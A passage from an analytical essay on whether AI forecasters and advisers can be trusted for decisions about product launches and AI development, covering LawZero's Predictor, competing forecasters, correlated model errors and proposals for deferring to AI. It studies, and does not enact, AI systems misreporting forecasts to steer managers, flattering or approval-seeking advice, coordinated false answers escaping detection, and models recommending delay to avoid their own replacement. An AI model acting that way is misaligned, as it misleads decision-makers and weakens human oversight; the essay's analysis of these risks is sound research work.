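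For the managers, the main drawback is that the forecast leaves out the effect of acting on it. They could ask what would happen if they released the product without having read the answer. The answer would be useful as long as it affected employment only through their decision whether to release the product. But if they used the system's explanation to redesign the product, or published the forecast and students stopped training as accountants, the forecast would not account for those changes.

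### Two forecasters with opposed scores

Researchers have also proposed making forecasters compete. This might help the managers because a single system can sometimes improve its expected score by misreporting. Suppose again that its private estimate of the probability of a fall in employment is 0.7 if they release and 0.4 if they hold back. Its expected Brier score is 0.21 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second, so it does slightly better if they release. If it reported 0.9 for holding back, the managers would release, and nobody would score the false figure.

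We can add a second, equally informed system and score each one by the other's Brier score minus its own. If both report 0.7 for release and 0.4 for holding back, each has an expected score of zero whatever the managers do, so neither gains by steering them. If one system instead reports 0.9 for holding back, it still scores zero if the managers release, but its expected score is −0.25 if they hold back.

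This doesn't solve the bank-run problem if the published figure is the average of two forecasts. If one system forecasts 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average of 0.5 triggers the panic, and the second system wins by about 0.81. The organisers would need to ask each system how likely a run would be after each figure they might publish, then choose the figure themselves.

Competition suits the managers' question better than hidden forecasts do, because each system forecasts what will happen if the managers take its advice. But scoring the forecasts requires real outcomes, so the managers would wait until 2036 for the scores. Competition also doesn't penalise mistakes that both systems make, so if both wrongly reported 0.2 for a release, they would still tie.

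### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero would make the Predictor's own answer part of the question. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, draw on Armstrong and O'Rorke's work but ask what would happen if the Predictor gave the answer q, for several values of q. In the bank example, the Predictor would give a run a probability of 0.05 if 0.05 or 0.30 were published, and 0.95 if 0.60 or 0.95 were published. Each question has only one right answer, so the Predictor has no choice between futures.

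Something still has to choose which figure to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March that the choice could ignore consequences, for instance by favouring the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, it doesn't settle the bank example, because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from 0.5. In July, Bengio and colleagues gave the choice to the code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to pick the consistent forecast with the lower probability of harm, which here is 0.05.

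This gives people control over the choice, but it makes the published number partly a policy decision. A depositor who saw 0.05 would not know that 0.95 would have been just as accurate. Publishing both numbers would be more candid, but depositors would react to that too.

LawZero's remedy comes closest to what the managers want, because they could ask what would happen to employment if they read a certain forecast and then released the product. The Predictor's causal models are also meant to separate the effects of the release from things that tend to accompany it, such as similar launches by rivals. But Fornasiere and colleagues call getting these hypothetical answers right an open problem. Past records contain few cases of people responding to an AI forecaster they trusted this much.

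### Could it compete with AI agents?

AI agents can run experiments and learn from the results, while the Predictor learns only from the records it is given. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, asked whether this would make it less intelligent, or knowledgeable but useless at practical tasks. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would teach people, and that it can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. He expects the Predictor to cost about as much to train as current models, and thinks it might be more capable because it reasons about causes. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably have invested more in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies were too absorbed in competing with one another and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

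Without a trained Predictor, nobody can settle this dispute. The dispute matters less for forecasting than for most other uses, because the managers need only two good probabilities from the Predictor and can carry out the launch themselves.

Companies could build an agent from the Predictor by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Wiblin recalled that critics once raised this as an objection, but Bengio now plans to do it, using the same network to also estimate the harm from each action. Redwood Research warned that such a search can exploit a forecaster's errors. Bengio wants to prevent this by training action selection and harm estimation together and rejecting actions when the harm estimate is unreliable. The July safety argument doesn't cover such agents.

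### Could goals arise anyway?

Training might produce a network that pursues a goal it was never rewarded for pursuing. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its planning in the Explainer's statements or make coordinated errors that worsen its training score. The second point is weaker for distant forecasts, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for 2036. Training can therefore detect a false answer only if it conflicts with the data or with the system's other answers. A set of false answers that fit together could go undetected, as it can in consistency tests.

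When asked at a 2025 talk which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of the Predictor's statements might drift. For instance, "Employment will fall" could come to mean "Most economists will say that employment fell". The answers would still look sensible whenever the economists were right.

This is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say. LawZero argues that a single statement has to explain many different records, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, and that a wrong meaning would fit them badly. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold knowledge that never appears in words.

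### What it would know about 2036

The safety argument compares the Predictor's answers with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data, so it does not guarantee that the data are informative about 2036. Suppose two theories explain the past equally well. In one, workers displaced by software always find other jobs eventually, and the probability of a fall in employment is 0.2. In the other, they find them only while there are tasks that software cannot do, and the probability is 0.8. An honest Predictor would average the two probabilities and report 0.5.

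Bengio hopes that learning causes will help the system when conditions change, because the laws of physics, for example, stay the same even when the world looks different. Bengio and colleagues formally require that every future event follow a causal mechanism that has already operated in the past. This is easy to accept for a planet's orbit, but in a labour market transformed by AI, the relevant mechanism may have left few traces in the records so far.

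When Wiblin asked how well the approach would carry over to social questions, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could fail by being too uncertain, which he considers the right response to a lack of evidence. The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that a Predictor with limited training could be overconfident on rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail in untested conditions.

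If the Predictor did report 0.5, the managers could at least look at the statements behind the number. They might see that the forecast depends on whether displaced accountants find other work, which they could begin to measure after a small trial release.

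## Disagreement between separately trained systems as a warning

LawZero has yet to show a working Predictor, but the managers can already put their question to AI systems from several companies. Suppose their own company's model gives a 0.2 probability that employment will be lower in 2036 if they release the accounts software, and a rival company's model gives 0.7. At least one of the models is unreliable on this question. The managers can't tell which, but they learn of the disagreement before the launch and could treat it as a reason to stop and find out why the systems differ.

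### What a second system can expose

A second system is most useful for detecting faults that only one system has. The company's model may have misread a study, or its training may have taught it to favour the company's products. If it computed 0.7 but reported 0.2 to get the software released, a rival's system would probably have no reason to misreport the figure in the same way. The managers only need to notice that the two numbers are far apart, whereas a staged debate requires someone to judge the arguments.

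Comparing the systems does not reveal a mistake that both make. If both learned from the same books that new software always creates as many jobs as it destroys, both will reassure the managers. Two systems trained on human approval could also both notice that the managers want to launch and shade their answers to please them.

How much a second system helps depends on how often it errs on the same questions as the first. Suppose that two systems each give false reassurance on 10% of yes-or-no questions and make no other mistakes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and the second system exposes 90% of the first one's errors. If the errors have a correlation of r, and each system is wrong on a share p of questions, both are wrong on a share

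p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, this comes to 0.01 + 0.054, or 6.4% of questions. The second system now misses 64 of every 100 errors the first one makes.

| Correlation between errors | Both systems wrong | Share of the first system's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

The last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.6 removes 60% of the second system's value as a check, however accurate the two systems are.

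When one AI writes software and another checks it, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring how strongly their failures are linked by dividing the rate at which both fail by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and the example gives 0.064 ÷ 0.01 = 6.4. The managers could calculate the same ratio for two forecasters from resolved questions, though nearly all of those would have short horizons.

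### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Some early systems treated disagreement as a warning instead. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, part of the wing-flap control disconnected itself if two programs' outputs stayed too far apart.

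In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. They then ran every program on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of cases.

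Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students had made the same subtle error, assuming that a program could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults either. In a preliminary analysis, all of them appeared in programs from both universities. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

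Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial screening. If they had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures in a million cases, but there were 429. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

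Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs written by different agents. In 158 of these pairs, both programs failed on some cases, and in 87 of the 158 they failed on exactly the same cases. Comparing the two programs' outputs in any of those 87 pairs would never have revealed an error.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team of three. But one very bad program had produced more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. The worst teams still failed on 419 cases, presumably because at least two of their three programs had used the wrong circle. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similarly mixed result across 224 programming problems. Programs from different models were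 more varied than programs from one model, but they failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### How often language models err together

The largest comparison of models' mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of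 the questions they both missed, though they had no publicly stated connection.

The 60% can't replace r in the earlier formula because it comes from multiple-choice questions, where two wrong models can still reveal an error by choosing different answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree. The managers need to know how often both systems are wrong at once.

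Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that comes closer to this. It adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of yes-or-no questions. The two systems in the example, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, agree on 92.8%. The measure divides their agreement above 82%, which is 0.108, by the most it could be, 0.18. The result is 0.6, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues calculated this measure for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, two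 of today's best systems would be a worse check on each other than two mediocre ones, though they would also have fewer errors to catch.

Adding more systems helps less than one might expect. The formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software, and their votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. However many systems the managers ask, the formula never gives more than 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between errors. That limit is about 1.7 when r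 is 0.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding equally correlated models to a group need not drive its error rate to zero.

Only one of these studies measured forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without letting them search for news. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

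That figure exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters both give 0.7 to events that happen 70% of the time, their errors are −0.3 when the event happens and 0.7 when it does not. Their errors have a correlation of 1 even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A clearer sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing the models with one another would not have shown this.

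All such measurements are open to the doubt that models may miss the same questions because those questions are hard, rather than because the models share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the exam data from Kim and colleagues while allowing some questions to be harder than others. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the reanalysis had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, this method classifies the questions in it as hard and finds nothing unusual. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether hard questions or a shared blind spot explained the common errors in the smaller collection.

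The managers get no warning when both systems are wrong in the same direction, whatever the cause, but the cause does affect the remedy. A system with different training should help if the two fail together because they had similar training, but it won't if they fail together because ten-year questions about employment are hard for everyone.

### Why rival developers build similar systems

Competing companies still train their models on much the same public text. They may also use similar data for safety training and train one model on another's output, which can pass on its mistakes. Ghanem points out that choosing a different supplier removes only some of these links. Spiro suggests that training on human feedback may also push models towards similar habits of judgment.

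Separately trained forecasting systems can also agree because they draw on the same news and market prices. If two systems both repeat a market price, they will agree even if neither has analyzed the question. The managers can at least keep the systems from influencing each other by not showing either one the other's answer.

Some alignment researchers expect advanced systems to become more alike, for economic reasons. Training the first very capable system will cost far more than running copies of it, so most organisations will rent or adapt that system. Those that build their own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use existing AI to help build its successors, which may inherit its faults. The systems would therefore tend to be either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy. If they were untrustworthy, their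 similar reasoning might also make it easy for them to coordinate their answers, and managers would see agreement when they needed a warning.

Other researchers doubt that systems built by similar methods must have the same aims. Developers adapt a general model to each task with different data, and this last stage of training may determine much of its behavior. The reply is that once a model is general enough, the last stage only changes which task it does, not its aims. Similar systems may also fail to coordinate, as humans often do despite having very similar brains.

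The managers could look for a different kind of check, such as a simple statistical projection of employment, whose assumptions would not come from the same books. They could also ask a human economist, though people may have some of the same biases. Spiro found that the models leaned too far towards "yes" on largely the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. The correlation was 0.87, but it rests on only five topics.

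### Averaging a disagreement away

The best forecasting systems already collect several forecasts on each question, but they use them to produce one number. In *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and searches for evidence to resolve them. It combines the results into a single forecast, and a final statistical step moves that forecast away from 0.5 to correct for excessive caution.

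A warning rule needs this search for evidence, but the user never learns how far apart the agents were. The developers first asked a model to read and weigh all the forecasts, but this did worse than a simple average because the model paid too much attention to outliers. A warning rule has more reason to attend to them, since an outlier may be the only system that has noticed a danger.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran the same model several times on each question and tried a formula that moved the final forecast towards 0.5 when the runs' forecasts were far apart. When Murphy tuned the formula for accuracy, the best setting made no such adjustment.

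There is a good mathematical reason to average. Suppose that one system gives the managers a probability of 0.32 and another gives 0.62. The average is 0.47. Whatever happens in 2036,

average of the two Brier scores = Brier score of the average + variance of the forecasts.

Each forecast is 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and averaging improves the expected score by that amount. The improvement is larger when the forecasts are further apart. But managers who see only the 0.47 can't tell whether the systems disagreed or both forecast 0.47, and only a disagreement gives them something to investigate.

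*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can hide correct answers. Fifteen models answered legal questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Those figures allow a rough test of the alternative, which is to use the best model's answer but stop whenever any other model disagrees. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions. Every model was wrong on 1.6%, so the best model's other errors, on 7.9% of questions, were ones where at least one other model disagreed and was right. The rule would therefore have flagged at least 83% of the best model's errors. It would also have flagged its correct answers to any question that at least one of the other 14 models got wrong, which could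 easily be most of its correct answers.

### Turning a split into a question

Disagreement between models gives some information about which answers are wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer exam questions and measured how unlikely each answer was according to a second model. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On a broad knowledge test, the rate was 73% using the second model's measure, compared with 59% using the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model did not have to be larger or better, as long as it came from a different family.

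*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, describes testers who unknowingly accepted a faulty translation. They found the error only because they tried a second model to save money and it gave a different result. The paper treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right, since models share training data, and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check the answer.

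To turn this into a rule, the managers would have to choose in advance how large a gap should stop the launch. Some gaps are only noise. On one question in Murphy's study, five runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.20. If two systems varied that much around the same average, single answers from them would differ by more than 0.2 almost half the time, but averages of 16 runs from each would do so only about once in 200 comparisons. The managers should therefore average each system's runs to reduce noise, but keep the two averages separate.

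Honest forecasters also differ because they weigh evidence differently, and this probably matters more over long periods. In the earlier example of a government ban on the software, risk estimates of 3% and 6% a year become 26% and 46% over ten years, so a gap of 3 percentage points grows to 20. A disagreement threshold that works for one-year questions would then trigger constant false alarms on ten-year ones. But the gap could instead shrink over longer periods if both systems know so little that they fall back on the same historical average. Researchers could settle this without waiting for any outcomes by comparing forecasts on ForecastBench, where forecasters answer the same questions for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

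Frequent false alarms would make the rule burdensome. If the company's model gives false reassurance in 10 of 100 launches, and the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second system exposes 3.6 of the 10 on average. If the systems also disagree honestly in a tenth of the other 90 launches, there are 9 false alarms, and only 29% of all alarms are correct. With independent errors, the figure would be 50%. Even at 29%, the alarms are far more informative than those of the watchdogs in Christiano's story, which raised the alarm about nearly everything.

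The managers should also compare the systems' estimates of how much releasing the product would raise the risk. If one system gives a probability of 0.7 for a release and 0.4 for holding back, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.2, they disagree about the labour market but agree that the product adds 30 percentage points to the risk. If the second system instead gives 0.7 for both options, the forecasts for a release match, but the systems disagree about whether the product adds any risk.

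When the systems' forecasts disagree, the managers need to find the premise behind the disagreement. For the earlier forecasts of 0.32 and 0.62, they could ask each system for the probabilities it relied on.

| Premise | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Most displaced accountants find other work | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Employment falls if they do | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Employment falls if they do not | 0.8 | 0.8 |
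| Employment falls | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The whole gap comes from the first row, and the managers could begin to test that premise with a trial release in one region. A year of evidence could show that one system was badly wrong about the start, though it would not settle what happens over ten years.

Real explanations will not be this easy to match up, and the managers would have to compare the ideas in them rather than the wording. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined a common measure of whether models write alike. On that measure, between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above the threshold for being nearly the same.

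A third AI system asked to decide which forecaster is right could favour the one whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel and colleagues found this bias in AI judges. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

### When nobody knows what the warning means

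Red signals work on a railway because a stopped train is usually safe and engineers know how to find the fault. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that AI developers are in a much worse position. Its example is OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull might fail, the company answered that it had sensors to detect any weakening. Passengers heard a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, and afterwards the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

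According to the essay, OceanGate had measurements but no theory of which readings meant danger. The company had also dismissed its director of marine operations, who had warned that monitoring was not enough. An agreed threshold and someone with the authority to enforce it might have stopped the later dives, but only if the company had known where to set the threshold.

This objection is weaker for the accounts software than for advanced AI. The managers can delay the launch, they know roughly what a labour economist would measure, and a regional trial that went badly would do limited harm. Suppose two systems disagreed about whether the developer's next AI model would resist correction once it was widely used. Nobody has a well-tested theory that would identify the premise to check, and a trial release might be too dangerous. The developer could still wait, but it would need some idea of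 what evidence would let it proceed. Otherwise it would face pressure to explain the disagreement away, as OceanGate did with the bang.

Parts of a warning scheme are already in use. *AIA Forecaster* searches for evidence where its agents disagree, and the testers in *Beyond Leaderboards* store every model's results so that they can look up disagreements later. Neither stops a decision when systems from rival developers disagree about its distant consequences, and it is unclear whether any AI developer or safety institute has tried that. An institute could test the idea cheaply by asking systems from several developers a few thousand questions that resolve within a year, recording every disagreement before the outcomes are known, and then calculating what share of the bad forecasts the systems had disagreed on.

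## Whether developers should ask: AI advice on AI development

The company could withdraw the accounts software if it did badly in a regional trial, but a bad decision about whether to build and release its next AI model may be much harder to undo. The company could ask its current model what the new one will lead to. That model can draw on a great deal of information about AI, but the company trained it and has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

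### Decisions that already rest on forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met one of its own safety thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company said its decision rested on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

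A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had once failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards.

The measurements were also close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from the unredacted report that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. An error of less than 2% in that figure would be enough to change the conclusion.

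Outsiders cannot assess the forecasts behind the November decision. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

The even larger decision of whether to keep building AI also depends on a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes this promise but disagrees with the belief behind it, arguing that very low risk would take many years of slower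 development. A developer that never consulted an AI would still have to act on forecasts like these, made by its own staff.

### A parliament of advisers

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, proposed a way to train AI advisers that could improve on the staff's judgment. He was answering the objection that an AI trained to do research beyond its trainers' ability will only repeat their mistakes. Graders would assess how an AI agent reasons, such as whether it updates sensibly on evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, so they would be less tempted to reward agreement with their own views.

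The developer would train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. When the developer asked whether to deploy a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then return a combined answer.

Clymer would test the agents first. The developer would leave everything written after 2020 out of their training data, then check whether they forecast later events better than people do and rediscover key results in major research fields. The advice would only have to be better than the conclusions people would otherwise reach.

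A 2020 cutoff suits this decision well, because the agents could try to forecast what followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But that is only one case, and good forecasts would not prove that the agents report honestly on questions nobody can grade. Clymer describes an agent that learns a great deal about the minimum wage and then tells politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. He concedes that his method fails if agents seek approval, and he hopes that agents that start out reasonably well aligned will monitor and correct one another.

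One commenter replied that agents trained to look well aligned will look that way whatever goals they have acquired. The same training could also give every member of the parliament the same bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between systems from rival developers.

### What an AI needs before people defer to it

Ryan Greenblatt considers a more drastic step, full deference, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* AI systems would then do almost all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. They would need good judgment even in fields where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt aims for roughly the judgment of the best human experts in AI safety. Those experts disagree a great deal, but he thinks many of them reason well enough for the purpose.

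One of his tests uses forecasting to find out whether a system applies all its abilities to a task. The developer never trains the system on forecasts, then gives it a huge budget and asks for the most accurate forecasts it can make of events missing from its training data. A system that tried its best might train a copy of itself to forecast, and allow for differences between the copy's data and its own. A system that only wrote a plausible report would probably score worse.

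In another test, the developer weakens the supervision by training versions of a system with poorer graders and shorter tasks, then measures how each version behaves on harder work. If behaviour gets much worse as the graders get poorer, the developer should expect problems on questions that no one can grade.

Developers can also use AI to compare methods of reasoning, by giving copies of one model different methods and seeing which would have predicted past events best. Such comparisons are rarely possible from human history, because people who favour a certain method have seldom left a long list of predictions.

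Greenblatt expects strategic decisions to be harder to test on historical examples than research is. He suggests that people could keep making those decisions for a while after handing over other work, though this would slow things down somewhat. Whether to build the next model is a strategic decision, so it would presumably be among the last that people handed over. He also thinks that a few months would be too short to test all this well. He thinks deferring to AI in a rush would be very dangerous, but might still be the best option left if nobody could secure more time.

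### Might a good adviser recommend slowing down?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. It suggests that those systems might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they could not solve the alignment problem. Other writers in 2026 treated this as a reason to work on AI judgment. An AI adviser that reasoned well about policy would notice if uncontrolled self-improvement was likely to end badly, and leaders who had found it reliable on smaller matters might listen.

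Some add that AI systems have their own reason to object to new models, since developers discard each model once its successor is ready. That would make their warnings less useful, because a system that wanted to avoid replacement would recommend delay whether or not the next model was dangerous. An obedient system has no such wish, so its warning would be better evidence of danger.

Current systems sometimes recommend slowing down. Ahn (2026) put the question to three of them in *챗GPT·클로드·제미나이에 물었다* ("We asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini"), a September article on a South Korean news site. All three answered that methods of control were falling behind AI's abilities. Claude Opus 5 favoured slowing the most advanced AI, with independent verification and wide agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured slowing only models whose abilities clearly outran people's capacity to evaluate and control them. Gemini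 3.1 Pro called a general slowdown impractical and favoured speeding up safety research instead.

GPT and Claude both added that their training might have influenced their answers. Claude's answer resembles the position Anthropic published in June, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. One answer can't show whether the model learned the company's view or whether both found the same arguments convincing.

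### Training away bad news

Developers have reasons to prefer some answers over others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's securities filing as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A model that kept calling such a plan too dangerous would be awkward for any developer. Even if nobody ordered a change, raters might mark alarming answers as unhelpful, or managers might choose the less alarming of two versions. This argument is about incentives and does not show that any developer has done this.

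Suppose, for example, that the next model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that an adviser warns about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose such training then makes the adviser more optimistic, so that it warns about only 20% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones.

| Adviser | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
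| Before the training | 50% | 6% |
| After the training | 71% | 17% |

The few remaining warnings are more credible than before, but reassurance now lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to 17%. If releasing a dangerous model would be ten times as bad as delaying, the company should delay whenever that probability is above 10%. It could therefore release the model on the original adviser's reassurance, but not on the cheerful one's. Managers who did not know about the training would think the probability was 6% instead of 17% and release the model.

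### Slow feedback and early deference

Even a developer that wanted the truth might find it hard to train an AI to give good strategic advice. Wei Dai, who disputed Christiano's account of corrigibility, points out that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill. Developers can supply that data in games, mathematics and programming, where AI has become superhuman, but not in philosophy or long-term strategy. Dai also asks whether anyone can improve AI judgment in those fields without making AI more capable in general. If not, work on a better adviser would bring forward the decisions people want its advice on.

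Anthropic has measured Claude's judgment over much shorter periods. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

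If a share s of a researcher's choices are wrong turns, the model's suggestion wins in

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

of all cases. That is more than half only if s is above 68%. Researchers do not know in advance which of their choices are the bad ones, so these results are a better argument for asking Claude for a second opinion than for letting it decide. Later models have probably improved. But Anthropic could judge these choices by how a work session turned out, and strategic decisions offer no such quick answer.

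Developers might defer to AI too early without deciding to, because staff who understand less of the work themselves have to rely more on what an AI tells them. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its latest risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zinner reports that the company has also warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as Claude speeds up the work.

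### Whether intelligence helps with the distant future

A more intelligent adviser may not be able to forecast much further ahead. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less as the forecast horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones a few days ahead, but further out no forecast can do better than the seasonal average.

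Imagine a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed average, with 70% of any departure from the average remaining a year later. Even the best possible forecast made h years ahead can explain only a share

0.7²ʰ

of the variation. This is 49% for one year, 12% for three years and less than 0.1% for ten. At ten years, a forecaster who always gives the average does practically as well as a genius.

Barak and Edelman also cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men, on which future chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and future doctors about 1.2. If the ability these tests measure were the key to long-term leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range.

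They therefore expect AI to be more useful as an engineer or adviser than as a chief executive. An adviser can explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share, and leave people to decide. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could assess until it was complete, and they see little evidence that such strategies would work better. They think short-range AI under human direction would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

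Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies the theory of chaos. Forecasts become no better than an average only in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, whereas wealth and technology have grown for a long time without settling. In a growing system, a small difference in understanding can matter more as time passes. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 34% larger after ten years, and one that grows by 4% is 48% larger, so telling them apart matters more over ten years than over one.

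Barak answered that simple rules capture such trends best and the rest is noise. Kosoy thought that fast processes drive slower ones, so a planner could start from the slow change it wanted and work back to the fast processes that would cause it.

Christiano's main reply was that late punishment or an accident of training could give a short-range system long-term goals, even if it planned no better than people do over long periods. So Barak and Edelman could be right about forecasting but wrong that short-range systems are safe under human direction.

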